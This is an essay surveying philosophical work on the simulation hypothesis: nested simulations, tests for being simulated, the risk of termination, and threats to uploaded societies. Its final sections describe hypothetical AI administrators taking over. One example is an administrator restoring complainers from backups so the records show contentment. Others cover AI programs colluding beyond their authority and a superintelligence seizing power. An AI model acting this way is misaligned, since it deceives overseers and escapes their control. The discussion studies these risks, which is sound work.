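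Margaret is about to run simulations. Whether this is evidence that she isn't in one of the 10,000 worlds depends on why those worlds contain no simulations. If they are small, or cover only earlier periods, she probably isn't in one. But if their simulators end them just before the inhabitants start simulations of their own, those inhabitants were also about to run simulations, so her situation doesn't help to rule these worlds out. Thomas's argument is therefore strong against drawing conclusions from simulations that are already running, but weak against Margaret's reasoning before she starts the program.

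Harris points out that success would also be informative. If people switch on a simulation full of conscious minds and their own world continues, they learn that they are not in a simulation where this is forbidden, though they may be in one where it is allowed. The result is evidence against one version of the simulation hypothesis and for another, but they get it only after they have decided to run the simulation.

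### Limits, kindness and recklessness

Greene considers several ways our situation might be safer than Margaret's. One is that simulators might allow some levels of nesting before ending any simulation. He replies that the risk would remain significant unless they allowed very many levels, and that we couldn't know how many they allowed. He could have strengthened this reply by pointing out that if each world contains 100 simulations, about 99% of all worlds are on the last permitted level, however many levels the simulators permit. Those worlds cannot safely add another level.

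Our simulators might also be kind and move us somewhere better when the simulation ends. Greene compares this hope to speculative theology, since people today disagree widely about morality and we can hardly predict the morals of our simulators. He is right that the possibility doesn't remove the danger. If half of all simulators would rescue their inhabitants, the risk would fall by half, but a risk that was 30 times the acceptable level would still be 15 times that level.

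Another possibility is that our simulators are reckless or irrational, or don't mind being terminated. We could then infer little about their behaviour from ours, or about ours from theirs. Margaret's reasoning would no longer go in a circle, because even if we were certain that we would never run simulations, we could not conclude that nobody had simulated us. Greene observes that this strengthens the case for restraint, because we could no longer take our refraining as a sign that running the program would have been safe.

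Greene last considers the objection that his argument would condemn nearly all technology, because every new computer adds to the work of simulating us, as do population growth and the exploration of other planets. He replies that these demands are limited and in principle predictable. Even a giant computer that proves theorems, or simulates billions of people in bliss, needs a fixed amount of computation. Only ancestor simulations, he argues, would multiply without end if nobody limited them.

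That difference is real, but it may not matter to the host. A simple memory limit depends on how much memory the inhabitants use, not what they use it for, so a large enough theorem-prover could trigger it before a small ancestor simulation did. Greene says he needs to show only that ancestor simulations are riskier than other technology. But under his premise about scientific conduct, any risk that is not exceedingly small is too much. If we can't rule out a 0.01% chance that giant computers would overload the host, the premise seems to forbid building them too.

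### Does a simulated computer cost anything extra?

A different objection is that building a computer inside a simulation may not add to the host's work. If the host already calculates the motion of every simulated atom on Earth, people who turn sand into processors are only rearranging atoms that the host was calculating anyway. Running nested simulations on those processors would not increase the load.

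The objection succeeds for a simulation with that much detail. It is also consistent with the fact that no computer can fully simulate another of equal power while doing other work. The simulated computers can never perform more computation than the host already uses to simulate their atoms, so each level is automatically weaker than the one that runs it. The nested simulations would have to be smaller or slower, and the host would never hang.

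But few simulators would have enough computing power for so much detail. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard use a physical estimate that one kilogram of matter could in theory perform about 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second, and put a human brain at about 10<sup>16</sup>. If reproducing a kilogram exactly takes about as many operations as the kilogram could perform, the same computing power could run some 10<sup>34</sup> brains. They therefore think simulators would probably vary the detail, calculating microscopic physics only when someone was looking closely or using it. In such a simulation, turning beach sand into a working processor would raise the computation it needs from almost nothing to a great deal. Greene's argument thus depends on the simulators having taken shortcuts, which is plausible if they want to run more than a few worlds.

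### Why the danger might mean that nobody simulates us

If Greene's argument is sound, it applies to the people in the basement too. They can't be sure that they are in the basement, so they have the same reason as anyone else to fear that running simulations would end their world. If they refrain, no simulations exist and we are not in one. Greene draws this conclusion for Margaret before she has finished her program. If she expects to leave it unused, for reasons that her counterpart in the basement would share, she should believe that she is not simulated, and she then has little reason to finish it.

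Harris uses this to argue for the second of Bostrom's three alternatives, that advanced civilisations almost never run ancestor simulations. Even a civilisation that can easily run a simulation has to consider what its simulated people will do. They may want to run simulations too, and so may the people they create, until somebody starts one that the basement computer can't support. Harris calls this the "back-breaking" simulation. It could destroy levels whose inhabitants had nothing to do with it. People nearer the basement might also foresee the danger and end any simulation whose inhabitants tried to create more. More efficient methods would not remove this uncertainty, because a civilisation that discovered them would learn only about the resources in its own world, not those of the basement.

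Harris accepts that humans have been careless about climate change and nuclear weapons, but attributes this largely to ignorance and the difficulty of collective action. A country that gives up its weapons may be defenceless against one that keeps them, whereas each civilisation has a selfish reason not to run simulations, whatever the others do. Greene argues that a civilisation that couldn't stop individuals from running simulations at home presumably couldn't control other dangerous technologies either, and would have died out already.

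The comparison with other technologies has a weakness. A civilisation that is careless with nuclear weapons may destroy itself, but a basement civilisation that is careless with simulations comes to no harm, because nobody is simulating it and could switch it off. Surviving other dangers may show that it is cautious in general, but not that it is cautious about simulations, and only a basement civilisation can start the first simulation.

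A few exceptions would undo the conclusion. Suppose again that 1% of civilisations reach the technology, and that each of these that ignores the danger of termination runs a million simulations. By the simulation argument's formula, fewer than 10% of people are simulated only if at most about one in 90,000 of the civilisations with the technology ignores the danger. Fear of termination may well make simulations rarer, but an argument that philosophers still dispute seems unlikely to persuade nearly every civilisation to hold back. Harris claims only that it is premature to give the simulation hypothesis a high probability, which is easier to defend than Greene's conclusion that, if Margaret's case applies to us, we should believe we are in the basement.

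### Which level would we be on?

Harris argues that even if we are simulated, we have no reason to think our simulators are in the basement. If people in the basement create many simulations, and the people in those simulations (level 1) are just as able and willing to create their own, level 2 will have far more inhabitants than level 1, and level 3 more again. Turchin and colleagues give an example in which a simulation of the 23rd century contains thousands of simulations of the 22nd, each of which contains thousands of the 21st. The 23rd-century simulation therefore contains millions of simulations of our own time. The chain ends at about our period because we can't yet run such simulations ourselves.

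Glitches, caused by programming errors or shortages of computing power, should be more common at higher-numbered levels, which are further from unsimulated reality. Harris assumes that nobody has observed a glitch, but concludes that, if we are simulated, we still have no reason to believe our level is especially low. There could be so many more simulations at the higher-numbered levels that most of the glitch-free ones are there too.

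Our world's long survival may be better evidence that few levels lie beneath us. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard note that a war or a loss of interest at any level between us and the basement could end every simulation that depends on it. If each level had, for example, a 1% chance per century of failing in this way, a world at level 1 would have a 1% chance per century of being lost to a failure below it, and a world at level 10 would have a chance of nearly 10%. If each level also runs more slowly than the one simulating it, whole civilisations could rise and fall near the basement during a single lifetime further up.

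They also dispute the claim that populations grow from level to level. Let *K* be the computing power that the average person in a civilisation devotes to simulations, measured in human brains, and let *e* be the fraction left after inefficiency. If the host needs two operations to carry out one simulated operation, *e* is one half. Simulating a person takes one brain's worth of computing plus *C* brains' worth for their surroundings. For each person at one level, the next level can therefore have

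*K·e* / (1 + *C*)

people. If *K* is a million, *e* is one half and *C* is close to zero, that is 500,000 simulated people for each unsimulated one. But if the simulated people devote as much computing power to simulations as their creators did, the host has to supply that power as part of their surroundings. *C* is then at least a million, and the ratio drops to just under one half. Each level has less than half the population of the level that runs it, so more than half of all people are unsimulated.

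This result holds only if simulated civilisations can run simulations on the same scale as their creators. If simulators end every world before its inhabitants begin running their own, *C* stays small and simulated people can again outnumber unsimulated people by hundreds of thousands to one. Large numbers of simulated people are therefore easiest to explain if simulators prevent nesting, either by ending worlds or by limiting the inhabitants' computers. Harris also says that if we are in a simulation, we have reason to think it has constraints against creating more. But if most simulators impose such constraints, few worlds exist at level 2 or beyond, and most simulated people live at level 1 after all.

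## Would discovering that a world is simulated put it in danger?

An experiment might also end a simulated world by revealing to its inhabitants that it is simulated. Physicists have suggested what evidence of a simulation might look like, and Greene argues that looking for it may not be worth the risk.

### Looking for a grid in cosmic rays

Physicists already simulate very small pieces of the universe. To calculate how the strong nuclear force binds protons and neutrons, they replace continuous space and time with a grid of points, in a volume a few femtometres across. A femtometre is 10<sup>−15</sup> metres, roughly the size of a proton. Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, asked what we would observe if somebody had simulated our whole universe on a cubic grid like this.

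The grid would limit how much energy a particle could have, because particles with more energy have shorter wavelengths and a grid can't represent a wave much shorter than the gap between its points. Cosmic rays, particles that reach us from space, have energies up to about 10<sup>11</sup> times the energy contained in a proton's mass. Beane and colleagues therefore conclude that the grid points could be no more than about 10<sup>−12</sup> femtometres apart. Their other limits, from precise measurements of electrons and muons, are hundreds or thousands of times weaker.

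Cosmic rays do become scarce at about that energy. The usual explanation is that the most energetic ones lose energy by colliding with the faint microwave radiation that fills space. If a grid were responsible, the most energetic rays would arrive unevenly across the sky, in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube, because a particle moving along the grid's axes would behave differently from one moving diagonally. If the grid were much finer, the collisions would stop the rays first and hide the pattern.

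Finding the pattern would not prove that anyone had simulated us, since physicists have also considered whether space itself is a grid. Failing to find it would show even less. Beane and colleagues admit that all but the earliest simulations would probably use improved methods, which would hide most of the effects they studied, though not the upper limit on energy. Bostrom objects that simulating the observable universe on a uniform grid would be absurdly wasteful. He expects simulators to use a rough model of people's immediate surroundings to generate what those people see.

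### Memory errors under 20 metres of rock

Alexander (2018), in *A Type of Simulation Which Some Experimental Evidence Suggests We Don't Live In*, looked for evidence in computer memory. A particle that hits a memory chip can change a stored value, which engineers call a soft error. If the host stores each bit of our computers' memory as a bit of its own, a particle that hits the host in the simulators' world could change a value in one of our computers, and no shield we built would prevent it.

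A 1996 report in IBM's research journal contains suitable data. Engineers ran 864 memory modules on the second floor of a building for 4,671 hours and found 24 soft errors. They then ran the same modules for 5,863 hours in a vault under about 20 metres of rock and found none. At the earlier rate, they would have found about 30.

This is evidence against a host that causes many soft errors, but a host could still cause a few. If the host caused a tenth of the errors above ground, we would expect three in the vault, with a 5% chance of seeing none. A host that corrected its own errors would cause none. If the simulation ran fast, the host's errors would also be rarer in the inhabitants' time. Alexander accepts that the argument rules out only a very specific type of simulation. He also notes that errors in the vault would not have settled the question, because something unknown inside our world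 might have caused them.

Beane and colleagues used existing measurements, and Alexander reinterpreted a study of memory chips, although Turchin and colleagues describe both tests as experiments performed to find out whether we are simulated. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* proposes a more ambitious test, which is to simulate a universe many times and see whether intelligent life emerges. The paper calls both outcomes inconclusive, and the experiment might also carry the dangers of nesting.

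### Greene's case against testing

Greene compares these tests to playing a round of Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. A player who survives has weak evidence that the gun is empty, while a shot proves that it was loaded but kills the player. Greene calls these the "boring" and "shocking" results.

A test of the simulation hypothesis that finds nothing unusual can't show that we are unsimulated, because a simulator could have programmed whatever we observed. In 2017, for example, some news outlets reported that physicists had disproved the hypothesis by showing that ordinary computers can't quickly simulate certain quantum systems. Greene answers that a simulator has to reproduce only our observations of those systems, and Bostrom adds that it could use a quantum computer.

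The shocking result is an anomaly that shows we are simulated. Greene argues that if the anomaly is real, we are observing a simulated world, and if it is an illusion created by the program, we are simulated anyway. This reasoning works only if the anomaly could not occur in an unsimulated world, which isn't clearly true of a grid-like pattern in cosmic rays.

Greene fears the shocking result because it would make the simulated history diverge from any that could have happened in the basement. Suppose that simulators want to know how world wars affect political systems. If the inhabitants discover that they are simulated and act differently as a result, their later history no longer shows how unsimulated people would have behaved, and the simulators might end the run. Greene makes an exception for simulations designed to study such discoveries. He thinks the danger comes from evidence that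 people in the basement could not have, so he regards philosophical arguments, which they would also have, as safe even if they convince us that we are simulated.

He gives no numbers, but we can write his reasoning as a formula. Let *q* be the probability of the shocking result, and let *d* be the probability that the simulators would respond to it by ending our world. Let *V* be the value of learning that we are simulated, *L* the loss if our world ends, and *B* the value of the boring result. The test is then worth

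(1 − *q*)·*B* + *q*·(*V* − *d*·*L*).

Greene treats *B* as negligible. The test is then worth running only if

*d* < *V* / *L*.

If termination is 1,000 times as bad as the knowledge is good, the test is a good idea only if *d* is below 0.1%. The probability that we are simulated affects how much is at stake, through *q*, but not whether the test is a good idea. Greene allows that simulators might reward us for the discovery, which would make testing more attractive, but he knows of nobody who has seriously defended the experiments on that ground. He concludes that the experiments' expected value may be negative and that their supporters have to take the risk into account.

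The objection Greene hears most often is that his argument is Pascal's Wager, which says we should bet on God because the possible reward is infinite. He answers that his argument needs only finite losses, so we can debate its probabilities and values in the usual way.

A better objection is that *B* may not be negligible. Suppose that *q* is one in a million, *d* is 10%, and termination is 100,000 times as bad as the discovery is good. The expected loss from the shocking result is then about 1% of *V*, so the experiment is worthwhile if the boring result is worth more than that. It might well be if the observatory also helped to explain where cosmic rays come from. Giving up deliberate tests would also remove only part of the danger, because astronomers would record the directions of cosmic rays anyway and could find a cubic pattern without looking for one.

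### Could the simulators hide the evidence?

A 2019 New York Times article urged people not to find out whether they are simulated. Scott Alexander's reply, *Don't Fear The Simulators* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), argues that simulators who would notice our discovery must be watching us closely, so they would know years ahead about an experiment that could reveal the simulation. They could fix the flaw it would detect or make our instruments give false readings. They would presumably also be running thousands or millions of other worlds, many of which would have reached the same experiment. Alexander thinks it would be strange for them to keep destroying worlds at that stage without ever fixing the flaw.

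Turchin and colleagues likewise think a simulation is much less likely to be terminated because of an observed glitch than because of overload, since simulators could remove glitches over many runs or rewind and correct them. Rewinding would still erase everything that had happened in the inhabitants' world since the last save.

Greene's relevance problem, that altering a simulation may spoil it for research, doesn't apply here. People in the basement who ran the same experiment would find no sign of a simulation, so a simulator who faked that result would keep the simulated history closer to the basement's, and the data would remain useful.

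Greene could answer that perhaps nobody is watching. One reader of the blog, who had run hundreds of thousands of simulations in graduate school, imagined a simulator who looks at the results only after the run ends. Such a simulator wouldn't stop our world when we made the discovery, though an automatic rule might. But whoever wrote that rule would have foreseen the discovery and could have removed the flaw instead. The danger is greatest if the simulator checks now and then, didn't foresee the problem, and finds it easier to delete a spoiled run than to repair it.

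This reply is much weaker against the worry about overload, because simulators can't fake computing power they don't have. Slate Star Codex therefore treats overload as the more serious concern, but expects us to have superintelligent advisers by the time it matters.

### Are the simulators simulated too?

In *Ancestor simulations and the Dangers of Simulation Probes* (2024), Braddon-Mitchell and Latham give a series of replies, each for readers not convinced by the one before. They first question whether simulators would care only about what could happen in the basement. Simulators who knew or suspected that they were themselves simulated might be especially interested in how a society discovers that it is simulated. They might even end simulations whose inhabitants seemed unlikely to discover this.

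To show that our simulators may well be simulated, Braddon-Mitchell and Latham count levels. Suppose that there are *n* levels including the basement, and that we are simulated. We are then on one of the other *n* − 1 levels, and our simulators are in the basement only if we are on level 1. If we are equally likely to be on any simulated level, the probability of this is

1 / (*n* − 1).

With two levels, our simulators are certainly in the basement. With three levels the chance is 50%, and with ten it is about 11%.

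It is doubtful that each level is equally likely, because some levels may contain far more worlds than others. Suppose that all worlds have the same population and that the number of worlds grows by a factor *r* from each simulated level to the next. The probability that our simulators are in the basement is then

1 / (1 + *r* + *r*<sup>2</sup> + … + *r*<sup>*n*−2</sup>).

This equals Braddon-Mitchell and Latham's figure when *r* = 1. The table shows how much it changes for other values.

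| Levels, including the basement | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 99% | 67% | 50% | 1% |
| 5 | 99% | 53% | 25% | 1 in a million |
| 10 | 99% | 50% | 11% | 1 in 10<sup>16</sup> |

Turchin and colleagues expect worlds further from the basement to be more numerous, which would make *r* greater than one and strengthen Braddon-Mitchell and Latham's conclusion. But if simulators usually prevent nesting, as Bostrom suggests they may, *r* could be far below one, and our simulators would probably be in the basement. Greene's argument about nesting also supports a small *r*, so the number of levels shouldn't be much of a problem for him.

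However, Braddon-Mitchell and Latham's argument doesn't require our simulators to be simulated. People in an unsimulated world can't be sure that it is unsimulated, so they too have a reason to be curious about what would happen if they found out that they were simulated. Slate Star Codex similarly argues that people who simulate universes have probably thought a great deal about whether they are simulated. It is therefore hard to believe that all simulators would see no value in a simulated world discovering what it is. But their curiosity would not necessarily protect a world that someone was running for a different study. A historian who simulates world wars may be glad that a colleague is studying such discoveries and still want to delete a run that one of them has spoiled.

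### How much would the discovery change?

Braddon-Mitchell and Latham reply that if the simulators care only about what could happen in the basement, the discovery would hardly affect the events they are interested in. Greene himself accepts that our ordinary beliefs would remain true in a simulation. There would still be trees and birds, and people would still have to deal with wars, pandemics and climate change. A climate scientist would have no new reason to change fields, and a young person who wanted to be a social worker could still become one. At most, some physicists might turn to studying the simulation.

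An anonymous referee suggested to Braddon-Mitchell and Latham that people might stop feeling in control of their own decisions if they learned that someone had created their world. The pair reply that many people, perhaps most, already believe an agent created the world. One of them also has early data suggesting that beliefs about outside control have little effect on people's sense of free will, though the pair put little weight on these data.

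They are probably right about most people's daily lives, but a simulator could still find that history had changed. Religious believers disagree about their creator, but this discovery would give everyone evidence they could check. Governments and companies might spend heavily on trying to contact the simulators. Beane and colleagues remark that it would then be interesting to consider communicating with the simulator or even controlling the simulation. Bostrom advises against any attempt to "hack the simulation", but somebody would probably try. Greene's argument requires only that the discovery significantly affects history, and a large programme of this kind might be enough.

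Braddon-Mitchell and Latham next suppose that the discovery does have large effects. They argue that people in the basement could also come to believe that their world is simulated, perhaps because of a faulty instrument. In their example, one basement laboratory tests whether its world is simulated. Researchers in another are fairly sure that it isn't, but want to know what would happen if the first laboratory announced convincing but false evidence that it is. They could find out by watching a simulated society that made a real discovery, because the public reaction would be much the same. The flaw that revealed the simulation would be the small departure from normal events that every "what if" question requires.

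This shows that the data would still be useful for some questions, but not necessarily for the one the simulators were asking. Something that can happen in the basement may be very rare there. If people mistakenly conclude that they are simulated in one basement history in a thousand, but the flaw leads to a discovery in every simulated run, the runs will badly misrepresent what normally happens. Simulators who wanted typical histories would then have reason to act, but they would do better to remove the flaw than to delete each run after the discovery, which would leave them with no data on later periods.

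### Crashes and precaution

A test might also end the world accidentally, for example by crashing the program. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham find no persuasive reason to expect this. They say it would take poor programming, which could just as well make the simulation fail in other circumstances. Programmers might even have been more careful about such tests, because the tests would be especially interesting.

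Testing whether a world is simulated may put it in some danger. If simulators save computing power by leaving out microscopic detail until someone looks, a test designed to find missing detail strains that part of the program. Software testers find bugs in a similar way, by giving programs unusual inputs. But ordinary particle physics also examines microscopic detail, and it has not crashed our world so far.

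Braddon-Mitchell and Latham claim that tests would endanger us only if all their replies were mistaken. This is true only of deliberate termination. A crash could destroy a simulation even if its simulators were eager to see the result, although they could restart it if they had kept a record.

Their earlier replies can still make *d* small. Suppose each of the three replies about the simulators' interests has an independent one in ten chance of being wrong. All three are then wrong in one case in 1,000, which is the 0.1% threshold for *d* if termination is 1,000 times as bad as the knowledge is good. But the replies are unlikely to be independent, because two of them rely on simulators being curious about such discoveries, and a lack of that curiosity would weaken both.

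Braddon-Mitchell and Latham argue that a very small chance of termination is not enough by itself to rule out testing. Simulators might end worlds that discover the truth, but they might also end worlds that fail to look for it. A precautionary principle that forbids any action that could possibly lead to catastrophe would therefore forbid both testing and not testing, so it can't be used to choose between them.

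This reply works against anyone who relies on bare possibility, but Greene weighs probabilities against values and requires the risk to be exceedingly small before we run the test. The danger of being shut down for making the discovery and the danger of being shut down for failing to look cancel out only if they are about equally likely. If simulators would end one world in 1,000 for making the discovery and one in 100,000 for failing to look, we should avoid the test unless its benefits outweigh the difference. We can also test later if we wait, but we can't undo a discovery.

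Greene and his critics therefore disagree mainly about *d*, the chance that simulators would end a world because it had discovered the truth. Greene expects simulators to behave like a researcher whose data have been spoiled. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham think the same researcher would find the data interesting, and Scott Alexander thinks the researcher would have prevented the problem. Greene's researcher must be able to simulate a civilisation but unable or unwilling to correct a flaw that its inhabitants can find. Such simulators are possible, but Greene's argument does not show that they are common.

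## How could a controlling system take over an uploaded society?

Uploaded people would already know that they live on a computer, so they would have more to fear from whoever controls it than from discovering that they are simulated. A takeover could happen in three ways. The owner of the host might use the power that comes with ownership. The software that administers the world might pursue its own aims. Or a mind or coalition inside might take control by copying, speeding up or improving itself.

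Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, describes a disaster of each sort, though his subject is the future of humanity and not specifically a society of uploads. He calls them "shrieks", futures in which highly advanced minds exist but achieve only a small part of what was possible and desirable. He thinks the probability of shrieks is substantial but gives no figure.

### Power over someone's computation

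A dictator whose subjects have bodies needs many helpers. Police have to make arrests, clerks have to keep files, and regimes have fallen because soldiers refused to shoot. Whoever controls a host can replace much of this labour with instructions to a computer.

One such instruction sets how fast each person runs. An opponent slowed to a hundredth of ordinary speed would need over three months to do a day's thinking. She would notice nothing strange until she looked at an outside clock, and by then her side might have lost an election she had only just heard about. Gizmodo has raised the question of "time-rate rights", such as a right for uploads to run in real time so that they can deal properly with the outside world.

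The controller could make as many copies of its supporters as the hardware can hold. Copying could also be used against opponents. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone could experiment on exact copies of a mind to find its psychological weaknesses, then exploit them in everyone copied from the same original. The host could also monitor people more closely than any secret police could, because it holds the complete state of every mind, including its memories.

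Backups limit what a rebellion can achieve. If a dissident wins over her neighbours, the controller can return all of them to a save made before they met. If rebels kill the ruler, a saved copy can take over the same day.

These powers require different amounts of knowledge. To pause, slow, copy or restore a mind, the controller can treat it as a file without understanding how it works. Changing someone's opinions is much harder. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, a book-length forecast of a world populated mainly by uploads, assumes that people will learn to emulate brains long before they can usefully reorganise them, apart from a limited set of tweaks. On that assumption, an early tyrant could restore a dissident from a copy saved a month earlier, before she became one, but couldn't edit her mind to make her loyal. Bostrom and Shulman expect that someone will eventually be able to reprogram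 a digital mind's goals directly. Such a change may be permanent, because the altered person no longer wants to reverse it. They suggest letting an earlier saved version of the person judge the change after seeing its effects, which would help only if the tyrant didn't control the saved versions.

### When the owner is the danger

Whoever owns the computers that run an uploaded society may already have power over its members without seizing anything. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) uses a definition by the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, under which one person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish, can get it only from the other person, and the other person is free to withhold it. An upload whose host computer has a single owner meets all three conditions, because she needs computation to exist. Chomanski compares her to a very small child, except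 that she has an adult's mind and her dependence may last her whole life.

Adults accept such dependence for short periods, for instance when they board a plane. Chomanski replies that passengers choose to fly, whereas a newly created mind has not agreed to anything. People who upload themselves could perhaps agree to it, but their children, born on the host, could not.

Chomanski imagines a genie who offers a man named Balthasar the chance to turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects. A device in the child's body would let Balthasar alter its personality or kill it at the press of a button. If everyone in Balthasar's world always did what justice requires, he could rightly accept. In a world of selfish and cruel people he should refuse, and inspectors could not protect the child because they would be cruel too. Real people fall in between, so Chomanski concludes that the ethics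 of creating minds under this kind of control depends mainly on institutions. He favours several competing institutions over a single central authority.

A well-meaning owner offers only limited protection, because the host can pass to a new owner through a sale, a death or a change of government. Suppose one new owner in 50 would abuse their power over the society, and the host gets a new owner every 20 years. Over 1,000 years the society has 50 owners, and the chance that at least one of them is abusive is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%. One abusive owner may be enough for a takeover, since that owner can prevent any further sale.

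In Bostrom's version of this danger, a small group controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals. If the superintelligence then becomes powerful enough to take over the world, the future may reflect only the group's idiosyncratic values. Whoever controlled such a machine wouldn't need the helpers that dictators have always depended on.

### Administrators with aims of their own

Somebody has to allocate an uploaded society's memory, keep its backups and decide who runs on which processor. If the society lives a thousand times faster than its owners, no person outside can approve each decision, so the owners would probably leave most of this work to software. That software needs authority to pause, move and restore people, so it could take over without breaking into anything.

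Bostrom gives the example of a badly programmed superintelligence that someone asks to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. An administrator could harm an uploaded society without such extraordinary abilities. If its makers told it to keep complaints to a minimum, it might restore everyone who complained from a save made before the complaint. It would have followed its instructions, and the records would show a contented population.

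Finnveden and colleagues, in *AGI and Lock-in*, think that people could probably learn to build AI systems that reliably pursue the intended goals, given enough time and investment. A dominant institution would find this easier than most, because it could use systems of roughly human ability, test them at length and ban competitors. But they warn that nobody has a solution yet, and that AI systems with the wrong goals may end up in charge before anyone finds one.

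Bostrom and Shulman want several groups in society to share control of any AI security force, to prevent a coup. They also discuss "treaty bots", AI systems that two parties who distrust each other build to enforce an agreement. The owner of a host and the host's inhabitants could build their administrator this way, but if they design it jointly, the more skilled side may hide a function that the other can't find. The less skilled side could instead design it and let the other inspect it, but only if the less skilled side can build a good enough system. Under either arrangement, the inhabitants would be in a weak position if the owner employed all the engineers.

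Dividing the work among several programs that are not supposed to communicate would limit what any one of them could do. But the programs might find a way to cooperate, and Bostrom and Shulman warn that AI could make collusion easier. The programs might exceed their authority this way even if lasting control was not their goal, for example because cooperating made a narrow task easier to finish.

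### One upload gets ahead

An uploaded mind could itself take over, a danger Bostrom calls "take-over by a transcending upload". In his scenario, people learn to upload minds before they build human-level AI. An upload is easier to enhance than a biological brain, because someone can run it faster, give it more computing resources or streamline its design. Past a certain point, the enhanced upload may work out how to make itself cleverer, and each new version is better than the last at designing the next. If this happens suddenly, one upload becomes superhuman while everybody else stays at roughly human level. It could then invent new technologies and, if it wished, prevent anyone else from uploading. The future would reflect the preferences of one egoist, which in the worst case would be "worse than worthless".

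Whether one upload can get so far ahead depends on how fast the improvement goes. Suppose that ability doubles every *T* months, and that rivals improve at the same rate but start *h* months later. The leader is then ahead of them by a factor of

2<sup>*h*/*T*</sup>.

If the leader has a six-month head start and ability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as able as its rivals, who could probably resist it together. If ability doubles every month, the same head start makes the leader 64 times as able. The gap would be smaller if the rivals could copy the leader's improvements, and larger if the leader could stop them from improving.

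Hanson's assumption about tweaks counts against this scenario, because an upload that can't usefully reorganise its own brain can't start the feedback. The timing also looks doubtful. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work, and Finnveden and colleagues expect AI of human ability to arrive before brain emulation. This objection is strong, because the estimates reported earlier put human emulation decades away. If it is right, a society of uploads will live alongside AI systems more capable than any of its members, and its administrator or an owner with such a system will be a greater threat to it than an ambitious citizen.

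### A hundred thousand person-years in a year

An upload could also gain a large advantage without becoming any cleverer, by making copies and running them faster. Suppose that an official with access to the host copies one loyal mind 1,000 times and runs the copies 100 times faster than ordinary life. In one year they supply

1,000 copies × 100 years each = 100,000 person-years

of work, as much as 100,000 people at ordinary speed.

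Hanson expects the cost of running an upload to be roughly proportional to its speed, so the 1,000 copies, each running 100 times faster than normal, need as much hardware as 100,000 ordinary residents. If a host has room for a million residents and is already full, the official has to take a tenth of the capacity from them.

The official could take much more of the host by slowing everyone else down. At a tenth of ordinary speed, a million residents use only a tenth of the host, which leaves the rest for loyal copies. The copies then do nine hours of work for every hour that the residents do. They also have far more time to react. While the slowed residents sleep for what feels to them like eight hours, a copy running at 100 times ordinary speed lives through about 11 months.

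For some purposes, 100,000 person-years from a single mind are less useful than the same amount from a varied population. Every copy begins with the same knowledge and blind spots, so if one can't solve a problem, a thousand may not either. Each copy also lives for a century during that one calendar year, which is long enough to change its mind about the official. To limit this, the official could reset every copy after a month of its own time, or about every seven hours on the host's clock, though this works best if the copies don't object.

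### Copies that would die for their lineage

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) argues that competition may favour minds that don't object. It uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

A superorganism's economic advantage comes from being able to delete members freely. People do their best work when they are rested and interested, and that state doesn't last. An employer could save an upload at her peak, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete it when the task is done. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output severalfold for work that takes under an hour. A superorganism could also try different kinds of training on thousands or millions of copies, copy the best performers to make the next generation and delete the others. Uploads who cared about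 their own survival would try to escape.

Some people already hold views that would let them accept being deleted. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Over a third leaned towards saying that the person survives, slightly more than leaned towards saying that she dies. Someone who thinks she survives may see deletion as no worse than forgetting a night out, provided that another copy carries on. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. Shulman adds that even an upload who cares only about her own future copies has a reason to make them care about one another, because each will then look after the rest.

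Shulman argues that in an unregulated market, employers would keep making copies until an upload's wage only just covered the rent on her hardware. Even a small advantage in earnings would then determine which uploads could afford to exist. Suppose that independent uploads earn 100 a day and spend all of it on rent. If members of a superorganism earn 110, they can bid the rent up to 105 and price out the independent uploads without using force.

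Shulman thinks that a country that allowed superorganisms might soon overwhelm one that banned them, because the economy might double in size every few weeks or less. Deterrence may also fail against superorganisms. He imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants in the retaliation. People who value their own lives would each face a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism could rebuild its numbers on captured hardware and might regard the losses as routine. Bostrom and Shulman similarly note that threats of personal punishment don't deter minds that are willing to die, and that a government might have to threaten the group's goals instead.

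Once in power, a superorganism could staff the army, police and civil service with copies of one tested mind, and replace each copy before its loyalty shifted. Shulman suggests there might be one such copy for each of the other residents. If all of them ran at the same speed, half of the host's computing capacity would go to watching the other residents. The same system could enforce a liberal constitution or a ban on weapons of mass destruction. Shulman thinks it might also curb ruthless competition between emulations, which could otherwise gradually remove whatever we value in them. He recommends choosing and testing the first emulations carefully, because their character might determine how the system is used.

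### Hanson's competing clans

Hanson agrees with much of Shulman's account. In *The Age of Em*, uploads earn little more than the cost of their hardware, and most are temporary copies that end after a short task. They see this less as death than as something they have chosen not to remember. But Hanson expects competing clans, whereas Shulman expects one or a few superorganisms.

A clan is the set of all copies of one original human. Hanson expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans. Members trust one another more than identical twins do today, so clans borrow money, bargain over wages and take part in politics as units. Shifting coalitions of clans may dominate firms and cities, at a high cost in lobbying. No clan rules permanently, because others can unite against it.

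Replying to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), Hanson expects loyalty to stay limited for several reasons. Evolution and business have both produced strong loyalty in small groups and much less in large ones. A team shares more values than a nation does. Copies that do different jobs adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learn into one mind. A superorganism that keeps resetting everyone to the same template loses those adaptations, so its members may be worse at each job than a rival's specialists. Training people for extreme loyalty might also make them less mentally agile.

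He adds that uploads could get most of the gains without shared values. Before making a copy, an upload could agree to a contract that gives the copy some resources and ends its life when it can no longer pay. The copy would remember agreeing to this. Even superorganisms would need property rights to protect their members from theft and enslavement by outsiders, and applying the same rules within the group would cost little more.

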